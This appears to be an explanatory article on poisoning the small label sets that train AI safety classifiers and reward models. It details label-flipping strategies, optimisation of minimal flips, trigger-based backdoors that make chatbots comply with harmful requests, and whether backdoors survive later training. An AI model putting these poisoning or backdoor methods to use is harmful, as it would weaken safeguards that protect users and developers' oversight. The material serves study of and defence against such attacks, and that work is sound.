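# Attacks on the small label sets that define learned safety boundaries

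## How do a few labels decide what an AI system treats as unsafe?

Companies that run AI chatbots need an automatic way to tell acceptable requests and answers from unacceptable ones. Nobody can write a rule for every case, so developers usually collect examples, have people or other models label them, and train a model to label new material the same way. The model's safety boundary is the line it learns to draw between what it allows or rewards and what it blocks or penalises. Two kinds of model learn such a boundary. A safety classifier labels requests or answers safe or unsafe so that the system can block the unsafe ones. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model, typically the chatbot.

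Controlling the labels therefore gives someone some control over the boundary. Someone who wants a chatbot to help with a dangerous request may be able to get that help by changing some labels from "unsafe" to "safe" in a training file, without touching the chatbot itself. Deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning. How far a given number of bad labels can shift the boundary depends on how the system derives the boundary from the labels and on how many correct labels are close to the bad ones.

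### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's training set consists of labelled examples, such as user requests marked 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its output for each example, the score, is close to the label. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its chatbots from assisting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The simplest design multiplies the chatbot's internal activations by learned weights, adds a learned constant and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

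OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional safety classifier curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy, but train the classifier only on the examples. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, so where the labels contradict the policy, it learns to follow the labels.

The developer picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. A safe item that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and an unsafe item that scores below it is a false negative. If the scores stay the same, moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other. Developers often choose the threshold by deciding how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse. Cunningham's team set their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot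 conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. The previous generation had refused 0.38%, enough to limit its practical use. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, allowed 1% false positives on about 5,000 harmless queries, most of them about biology or medicine. This kind of calibration measures false positives but not false negatives, because a collection of harmless queries contains nothing the classifier should block.

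An ordinary labelling problem at NVIDIA shows how much labels alone can affect a safety classifier. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had annotators (the people or models that supply labels) judge whole conversations, each a user's prompt and a model's answer. A conversation with a dangerous prompt counted as unsafe even if the model politely refused. When the team copied these labels onto the answers and trained a classifier on them, it judged answers no better than chance. It scored 0.52 on one benchmark using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. With new answer labels from a panel of three language models, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.88. The original mislabelling was widespread and unintentional.

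### Preference pairs and reward models

Reward models learn from preference pairs. To create a pair, an annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. A safety-related pair might contain a refusal and a compliant answer to the same dangerous request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that reasonable annotators may disagree about which answer is better.

The usual way of getting from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

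P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred over rejected) over the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences, which makes the reward model mathematically close to the classifier.

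The formula also shows why a wrong label can affect training more than a right one. Suppose the model already scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer. If the pair is labelled correctly, its loss is 0.13, and it pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.12, the slope of the loss. If the label is reversed, the loss is 2.13, and the pair pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.88. At this 2-point gap, it takes about seven correctly labelled copies of the pair to offset one reversed copy.

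Correctly labeled copies of a comparison offset a reversed label. If many annotators label the same comparison and a tenth of the labels are reversed, the best fit still scores the refusal above the harmful answer by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 points. But if the comparison occurs only once, with its label reversed and nothing similar in the set, the fit ranks the harmful answer first.

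Outside the coverage of the labelled pairs, the scores are extrapolated, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes them as underdetermined. It adds that a model may learn only coarse lessons about refusal or format from pairs whose rejected answer is obviously bad. The informative cases are boundary examples, which lie close enough to the line between safe and unsafe that their labels strongly affect where it falls.

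Developers then use the reward model's scores to train another model. In the standard method, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, they first train a language model to answer questions, then train a reward model on preference pairs. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler version called best-of-N, which samples 32 answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the top score, and retrains the language model on the kept answers, for three rounds. A misplaced boundary in the reward model thus passes into the chatbot through answers that no annotator read.

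Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves. The generative reward models that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compares with Bradley-Terry models write a critique before giving a score. Both designs still depend on someone's judgment about which answer is better.

### Why good labels are scarce

Many examples are easy to label. Almost anyone can tell that a request for a bread recipe is safe. Examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe take judgment to label, and sometimes require knowledge that few people have and not all of them are allowed to share.

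Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons is the extreme case. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. The agency drew up a list of warning signs over a year of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful output from the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Even with the list, a legitimate researcher and a would-be bomb maker can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic notes that the experts also had to write the list at a security classification level that let them share it with a private company. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated just over 300 prompts, and the agency checked whether the classifier's verdicts were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the accuracy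 as 96%. With 300 prompts, three wrong labels can shift the measured accuracy by one percentage point.

Cost also favours small label sets. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google method in which a language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds where examples with the two labels overlap, and human experts label only those confusing cases. The method reportedly reduces training data by up to 10,000-fold. The saving is sensible, but the resulting training set is almost entirely boundary examples, so each label has far more influence than it would in a large random sample.

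Published safety label sets from the past two years are mostly small by machine learning standards. *StepGuard* (2026), a classifier for AI agents that act in several steps, used 7,000 training examples, half safe and half unsafe. Bowers and colleagues trained classifiers for biological harm on sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 queries. Aegis2.0 has 34,248 samples, of which 12 annotators labelled 29,048. *DT-Guard* (2026) has a much larger set of 450,437 prompts because machines do most of the labelling. Its experts check only items where repeated machine votes agree that the original label was wrong, and items with split votes go into the set as "Borderline".

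A large dataset can also contain few examples of a particular danger. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) presents GuardZoo, a dataset for evaluating classifiers, for which 20 to 30 trained annotators labelled more than 10,000 items. Only 154 of those items concern terrorism and organised crime, and 70 concern child abuse.

Developers may assign the final labels for doubtful cases in bulk. The annotators of Aegis2.0 marked 10,196 items safe, 15,012 unsafe and 3,840 "needs caution". For their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues mapped the last group to "safe" to get a permissive classifier, and they note that the stricter mapping might suit a product for business users. This is a legitimate choice for a developer, but it uses one line of code to set 13% of the human labels, all for cases the annotators found ambiguous.

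Models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard depend less on labels because they take a written policy as input each time they classify something. When OpenAI released the model in October 2025, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still perform better. Labels also shaped the new approach, because OpenAI trained the internal tool behind it by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgments.

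### Moving the line

Label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, changes the labels and leaves the examples unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from attacks that alter the examples but keep the labels, and from attacks that change both.

A toy classifier shows the effect of flipping labels. Eight requests have risk scores from 0.1 to 0.8, in steps of 0.1. Annotators have labelled the four lowest safe and the four highest unsafe, and training chooses the threshold with the fewest errors. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 makes no errors, so it is set at the midpoint, 0.45. An attacker then flips the labels at 0.5 and 0.6 to "safe".

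| Threshold | Errors, honest labels | Errors, two labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 |

The best threshold is now 0.65, so the corrupted classifier allows every future request that scores between 0.45 and 0.65. Its decisions match all the labels it was trained on.

Suppose the developer then adds 1,000 easy cases with correct labels, each scoring below 0.1 or above 0.8. Every threshold in the table classifies them all correctly, so the error counts don't change and the threshold stays at 0.65. The number of corrupted examples (the poisoned count) is still two, but their share of the training set (the poisoning rate) has dropped from 25% to 0.2%. Three correctly labelled unsafe requests at 0.5 would have helped more than the 1,000 easy cases, because a threshold of 0.65 would then make three errors, while one of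 0.45 would make two.

In real experiments, a larger number of corrupted labels can also be a smaller share of the dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 corrupted preference pairs to a dataset of about 349,000 pairs and 2,000 to a dataset of about 44,000. The corrupted pairs came to 1% of the first dataset and 4.6% of the second. A percentage alone therefore gives little idea of how much work an attacker had to do.

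The toy example leaves out a lot. In a real classifier, the labels also shape the scores, and easy examples have some influence on them. When developers set the threshold to meet a false-positive target, the training labels don't determine it directly. In that case, flipped labels do damage by lowering the scores of some harmful requests below a threshold that still looks correctly set.

An attacker might want a filter to let harmful items through, among other goals. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes several campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail, hoping to retrain its spam filter to pass their later ones.

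An attacker may instead want the system to block harmless material. In the toy example, flipping the labels at 0.3 and 0.4 to "unsafe" lowers the threshold to 0.25. Researchers similarly raised the false positive rate of early spam filters by adding spam full of words from legitimate mail to the training data. The attacker's aim is to make the filter too annoying to use. NIST observes that an attacker who flips labels at random may need to change a large share of the data to ruin a classifier this way, and that the developer will usually see the damage in routine accuracy figures. But several mislabeled examples can be enough to change the verdict on a few chosen items. Recalibration doesn't fully undo the damage. If poisoning has pushed up the scores of harmless requests, a developer who raises the threshold to reduce refusals will also let more harmful requests through.

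The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a learned exception that applies only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. This requires a second property besides the risk score, which the toy example lacks, such as a particular phrase in the request. The attacker adds some high-risk requests that contain the phrase and labels them safe. The classifier can still apply a threshold of 0.45 to requests without the phrase, so ordinary tests may find nothing wrong, but a request scoring 0.8 passes if it contains the phrase. The first such attack, BadNets in 2017, used a small patch in the corner of an image as its trigger. Bowers and colleagues found that about 32 examples were enough to backdoor a safety classifier. Most backdoors require the attacker to edit the examples as well as the labels, but Zhao and colleagues cite one method, FLIP, that changes only the labels.

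## How many corrupted labels does it take, and does more clean data help?

More clean data helps against an attacker who wants to move the safety boundary for ordinary requests, as long as it includes correct labels on similar requests. It helps much less against a backdoor, because clean examples almost never contain the trigger. In experiments on language models, nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor even when researchers used a hundred times as much clean data.

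### The limit on the corrupted share

The theory of the worst case is decades old. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, imagined an adversary with unlimited computing power who can see everything the learning algorithm has done so far. Training examples arrive one at a time. With probability η, the adversary may replace the next one with anything at all, including a different item with a false label. The learner must produce a classifier whose error rate on honest examples is at most ε. Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee this in general once

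η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

If a developer wants a classifier to be right 99% of the time (ε = 1%), the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. Once that much of the training data is malicious, the developer loses any general guarantee.

The proof, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) reproduces, shows how an adversary can make two rules impossible to tell apart. Suppose the rules disagree only on one kind of request, which one labels safe and the other unsafe, and which makes up a fraction ε of honest examples. The request then appears with its true label at a rate of (1 − η)ε. The adversary uses all of its examples, a fraction η of the total, to submit the same request with the opposite label. The two rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). At that point, if ε = 1%, a set of 10,000 examples contains 99 from the adversary and 9,901 honest ones, about 99 of which are the disputed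 request. The learner therefore sees 99 labels each way and can only guess which rule is correct.

Collecting more data from the same sources doesn't break the tie, since a set ten times as large has 990 labels each way. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the limit holds for any sample size. The paper also proves that when the corrupted share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures the complexity of the rules under consideration. Leaving out constants, the first term for ε = 1% is 10,000 when Δ is a tenth of a percentage point, and a million when Δ is a hundredth. Data from a source that the attacker can't reach does help, because it lowers the corrupted share, η.

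Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate. If each label flips independently with the same probability, many algorithms can still learn to any desired accuracy, provided that probability stays a fixed distance below one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). With enough data, the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones on every topic. Careless labelers who get 10% of labels wrong at random may therefore do less lasting damage than an attacker who controls 1% of the labels.

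The overall percentage of corrupted labels misleads because an attacker can concentrate them on one topic. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, and 100 of them cover one hazardous topic, such as a class of toxins. Flipping those 100 corrupts only 1% of the dataset but every label on that topic. The classifier could then be right about 99% of requests and wrong about every request about the toxins. If the attacker can choose which labels to flip, 50 flips are enough to leave as many false labels as honest ones on the topic, because each flip removes an honest label and adds a false one. Real datasets have topics with this few labels, such as child abuse in GuardZoo.

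The guarantees end at this limit, but practical attacks may need more or less corruption. The learner in the proof has no information about the disputed requests except their labels. A classifier built on a language model already encodes some information about which requests are similar, so correct labels on neighbouring topics may help it resist an attack. However, it could also generalise a false label to requests that the attacker never touched.

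### Choosing which labels to flip

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out how few preference labels an attacker would need to flip to steer a reward model towards a chosen target. Their attacker is an annotator who can change the labels but not the prompts or answers.

The reward model in their analysis takes n numerical features of each answer from a language model, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. The dataset has N preference pairs. Subtracting one answer's features from the other's gives a list of n differences for each pair, and these lists form the columns of a matrix Φ. Let θ_O hold the honest labels, written as the probability that annotators prefer the first answer in each pair. Let θ_A hold the labels after some existing attack that produces the target reward model. The attacker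 wants the smallest change ζ to the honest labels that has the same effect:

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1

Here ‖ζ‖ is the sum of the absolute changes, which amounts to the number of flips. The last condition keeps every probability between 0 and 1. With this measure of the attack's size, the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

An attacker can get the same result with fewer flipped labels by choosing which pairs to flip. When training fits a Bradley-Terry model with fixed features, the labels affect the result only through Φθ, the sum of the feature differences weighted by the labels. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model. Suppose the only feature is the firmness of a refusal, and an attack flips three pairs in which the preferred answer leads by 1 on that feature. Flipping one pair with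 a lead of 3 changes the sum by the same amount, so it produces the same reward model.

With n features, the attacker has to match n sums and has N labels to adjust. If N is smaller than n, there is usually only one way to match them, so the attacker can't reduce the number of labels to corrupt. If N is much larger than n, many different sets of labels give the same sums, and the attacker can pick the set that requires corrupting the fewest.

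Kusaka and colleagues also derived bounds on the minimum cost. Write δ for the original attack's label changes, θ_A − θ_O. The matrix P = Φ⁺Φ, in which Φ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Φ, keeps the part of δ that affects the reward model and discards the rest. The attacker must pay at least

‖Pδ‖₂² / ‖Pδ‖_∞

which is the sum of the squared entries of Pδ divided by its largest entry in absolute value. For the upper bound, let c be the furthest that any entry of θ_O + Pδ strays outside the range from 0 to 1, and let s be the smallest distance between an entry of θ_A and either end of that range. The minimum cost is then at most the smaller of

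‖(cδ + sPδ) / (c + s)‖₁ and ‖δ‖₁

If Pδ gives valid probabilities without adjustment, c is zero and the attacker needs a total label change of at most ‖Pδ‖₁. If every pair has only one yes-or-no label, s is zero. In that case, when c is positive, the formula does not guarantee a smaller change than the original attack.

The attacker can often still succeed with fewer flips. In simulations, the number of flips needed always fell between the lower bound and ‖Pδ‖₁, which were about a factor of 3 to 4 apart. The reduction appeared once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features. P can keep at most n of the N dimensions in which labels can vary, so a larger dataset makes more of an attack's flips redundant.

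Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on real data, starting with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a chatbot write longer answers. They used the method to cut the number of flips, then trained models on both versions of the attack with direct preference optimisation. The table orders the results by the ratio of pairs to features.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, fewer flips |
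|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise with the ratio, as the theory predicts. A third dataset had 3,820 pairs, and the team set aside a fifth of them for testing. Features outnumbered the remaining training pairs, and the method saved nothing.

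On HH-RLHF, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker, and for Phi-3.5-mini it lost half its effect. It still needed many flips, since 5% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs is 8,040, and cutting that by 30.4% leaves about 5,600. With a larger dataset, an attack could be reduced further, but it also started with more flips. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can see every label and change any of them, whereas a single annotator may have access to only a small part of the set. The attacks targeted answer length, so the experiments don't show how many flips would make a chatbot unsafe.

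A developer can force an attacker to corrupt more labels by using a reward model with more features, at least if training leaves the features fixed. If training also changes the features, the theory allows a worse case in which the attacker has to match only one sum instead of n. Kusaka and colleagues think this case overstates what real attackers could do.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who either flips each label or leaves it alone. It examines direct preference optimisation for a simple class of models in which fixed features and adjustable weights determine the probability of each answer.

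Their method relies on a property of the loss function. A correct label and a reversed one push in opposite directions, with strengths that always add up to 1 (0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier example of a 2-point lead), so flipping a label changes the push by 1, whatever the scores. In Yang's setting, each flip therefore shifts the gradient (the direction and strength of the overall push on the model's weights) by a fixed vector, which the attacker can calculate without knowing how training will go.

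Training settles where the gradient is zero. At the attacker's target model, the honest labels produce some nonzero gradient g, which pushes the weights away from the target. The attacker must find comparisons whose shifts v_i cancel it:

minimise the number of flips subject to Σ v_i = −g

Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues propose a fast method that repeatedly picks the comparison whose shift best matches what remains to be cancelled. Their slower method searches combinations of comparisons and penalizes each extra flip.

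The paper also proves that some attacks are too small to work. Flipping one label shifts the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a training setting that scales how strongly the preference labels act on the model. Cancelling g exactly therefore takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. If g has length 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50. Because g is a sum over the whole dataset, adding a second copy of every honest comparison would roughly double both the length of g and the minimum number of flips.

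Variety among the comparisons helps as well. Let B be the length of the largest shift, and μ the greatest similarity in direction between any two, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No attack with K flips can hit the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

If g is ten times as long as B, the condition rules out only attacks with fewer than 10 flips when some shifts are parallel, but fewer than 100 when all are perpendicular. A dataset full of near-duplicates may therefore be easier to poison than a varied one of the same size. The condition resembles a certificate, which is a proof that corruption below a stated amount can't change a prediction, but it covers only one target model at a time.

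The experiments are small. Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, chose 7 to flip, and computed the target that those flips would produce. Both methods recovered exactly those 7 from the target, the slower one in 0.7 seconds and the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. Retraining on the flipped labels produced a model at a distance of 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the clean model. A larger test had 401 comparisons and 10 planted flips. The search can evidently be quick when a small set of flips can reach the target, but every test guaranteed in advance that such a set existed. It remains unclear how often an attacker starting from a harmful goal would find one, and even the 7 flips in the first test were 14% of its labels.

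### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

Many contributors can add data to a collection without being able to change anyone else's. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed an attacker in this position. For the simplest version of reward-model training, they showed that the attacker can reach a chosen target by adding at most about

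G × (2N + λ) / 0.28

preference pairs. N is the number of existing pairs, λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small, and G depends on the target and on the reward model that the existing data would produce. The 0.28 reflects a limit on how much an added pair can contribute, because its pull weakens as the model comes to agree with it. If G stays the same, ten times as much existing data means roughly ten times as many added pairs.

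This is an upper bound, so that many pairs suffice, but a cleverer attacker might manage with fewer. Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that the attacker *needs* a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset, but Nika's theorems don't prove this. Nika and colleagues have a lower bound for direct preference optimisation, but it subtracts N from a quantity that doesn't grow with N. For a large enough dataset, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. If the honest data already favours the attacker's target, the attacker doesn't need to add any pairs. The safest reading is that an attacker who can only append data may need a large amount.

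Flipping existing labels probably takes fewer corrupted labels than adding new pairs. By the time the model has reached the attacker's target, it ranks the two answers in an added pair as the label does, so that pair pushes with a strength of less than 0.5. A flip changes the push by 1, which makes it worth at least two added pairs with the same feature differences. However, an attacker who adds pairs can write new answers, and Nika's analysis assumes that these can have any feature differences the attacker chooses. The attacks in the proofs also consist of many identical pairs, or of a few kinds repeated many times, which an ordinary check for duplicates might catch.

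### When a fixed number is enough

In all of these analyses, honest data that opposes the attacker makes the attack harder or raises the number of corrupted labels needed to guarantee success. Experiments with backdoors gave a different result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

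The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds per combination. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was about as effective on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller.

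The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the problem of safety labels than the gibberish experiments, because gibberish is a nuisance but doesn't breach a safety boundary. Souly and colleagues trained the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally but answer them when the trigger was present. When they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger.

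The team repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and found the same pattern, although that model needed more poisoned examples. They also taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

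The "near-constant" number of poisoned examples needed may still grow slightly with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By those formulas, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about three poisoned examples for Llama and five for GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit similarly well. Training settings had a much larger effect. For the German backdoor in a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

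The make-up of the clean data helps explain why it did so little. For every poisoned example, the Llama datasets contained one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data, which doesn't show how to handle harmful requests, and it accounted for almost all of the growth to 100,000 examples. Even thousands of extra refusals might not have helped much, because none of them would show what to do when the trigger appears. Examples that pair the trigger with a refusal would contradict the backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write them on purpose.

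This also explains why the experiments don't contradict Kearns and Li's limit. Their error rate is an average over honest examples, so failures on a trigger that honest users never type don't affect it. A classifier can meet a 0.01% error target and still fail every time someone uses the trigger. The ratio of bad labels to good ones still matters when an attacker wants to change the verdict on ordinary requests about toxins, because the bad labels must outweigh the correct ones on those requests.

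Souly's poisoned examples changed the text as well as the desired answer, so the results don't show how many examples an attack would need if it only flipped labels. The team tested simple behaviours and left open whether more complicated ones would need more poisoned examples. Bowers and colleagues have since found similarly stable counts in safety classifiers.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

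A safety classifier can be deployed right after it learns from its labels, with no later training to weaken a backdoor. Chatbots usually go through several stages of training: pretraining on a huge body of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and often preference training or reinforcement learning (training guided by rewards). An attack on an early stage has to survive the later ones.

Souly and colleagues found that clean training could greatly weaken a backdoor if it came after the poisoned data. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 harmless examples. A similar number had made little difference when mixed in with the poisoned ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, more clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had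 spread the poison through the earlier data.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, to imitate teaching a chatbot to refuse. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, a full round of 2,000 brought it close to zero. The defender had the advantage of knowing which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues also describe two studies from 2024 with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, while most backdoors for harmful requests did not. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models.

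*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason to rely on later training. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer, using clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the command.

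The success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the smaller models, it was 51.9% and 13.1% by the end of training. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

Those figures are for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. The final success rate in the largest model averaged 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of tasks, in a single training run. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly's 250. The two attacks had different goals, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but planting a backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may take far fewer poisoned documents than planting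 one that remains strong in the finished product.

A backdoor introduced during fine-tuning goes through fewer later training stages that could remove it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in a smaller one. However, after clean reinforcement learning, the rates were 44% and 55%.

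Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that seems to have disappeared. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with a behaviour that helped them earn higher rewards. They left the reinforcement-learning data and the reward untouched. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of the behaviour to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of prompts used in that training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones. The effect depended on the poisoning rate, and the behaviour did not return in a model with a lower one. In the models where it did return, it had appeared in at most one answer in 500 just before reinforcement learning.

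## What happens to a model trained on corrupted preference labels?

Corrupted preference labels usually affect a chatbot indirectly. Developers first train a reward model on the labels, then train the chatbot on the reward model's scores. In published experiments, a few hundred bad labels could ruin a reward model's scores, but the damage often didn't reach the chatbot. It got through most easily when the chatbot already produced some of the answers the attacker wanted.

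### Corrupting the reward model

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The attacker is an annotator who wants the finished chatbot to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when a secret trigger appears. The annotator writes harmful prompts containing the trigger, receives two answers to each, and marks the more harmful one as better. A language model writes the answers, so the annotator has no control over them.

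Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on 42,537 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, because collecting new labels would have cost too much. In each pair, annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. The researchers added the trigger to the prompt and reversed the label in a random share of the pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the preferred answers, then built reward models from the fine-tuned models.

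The table shows how often each reward model gave the safer answer the higher score, on about 2,200 test pairs.

| Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
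| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two sizes, 212 corrupted pairs cut accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. Those pairs are 0.5% of the dataset (212 of 42,537), though one passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.05%.

A reward model that ignored safety would score about 50%, so the models that scored 44% slightly preferred harmful answers when the trigger was present. Even without an attack, the reward models agreed with the annotators only about 75% of the time, so a complete reversal would give about 25% accuracy. Poisoning 5% of the pairs made the reversal nearly complete, which explains why poisoning 10% had little further effect. Accuracy without the trigger never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points, so a developer who tested only on ordinary prompts would not have noticed the attack.

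Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those on one topic. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, both worked less well than picking pairs at random, and at 5% all three gave about the same result. Six other triggers produced similar trends.

### Why the chatbot was harder to corrupt

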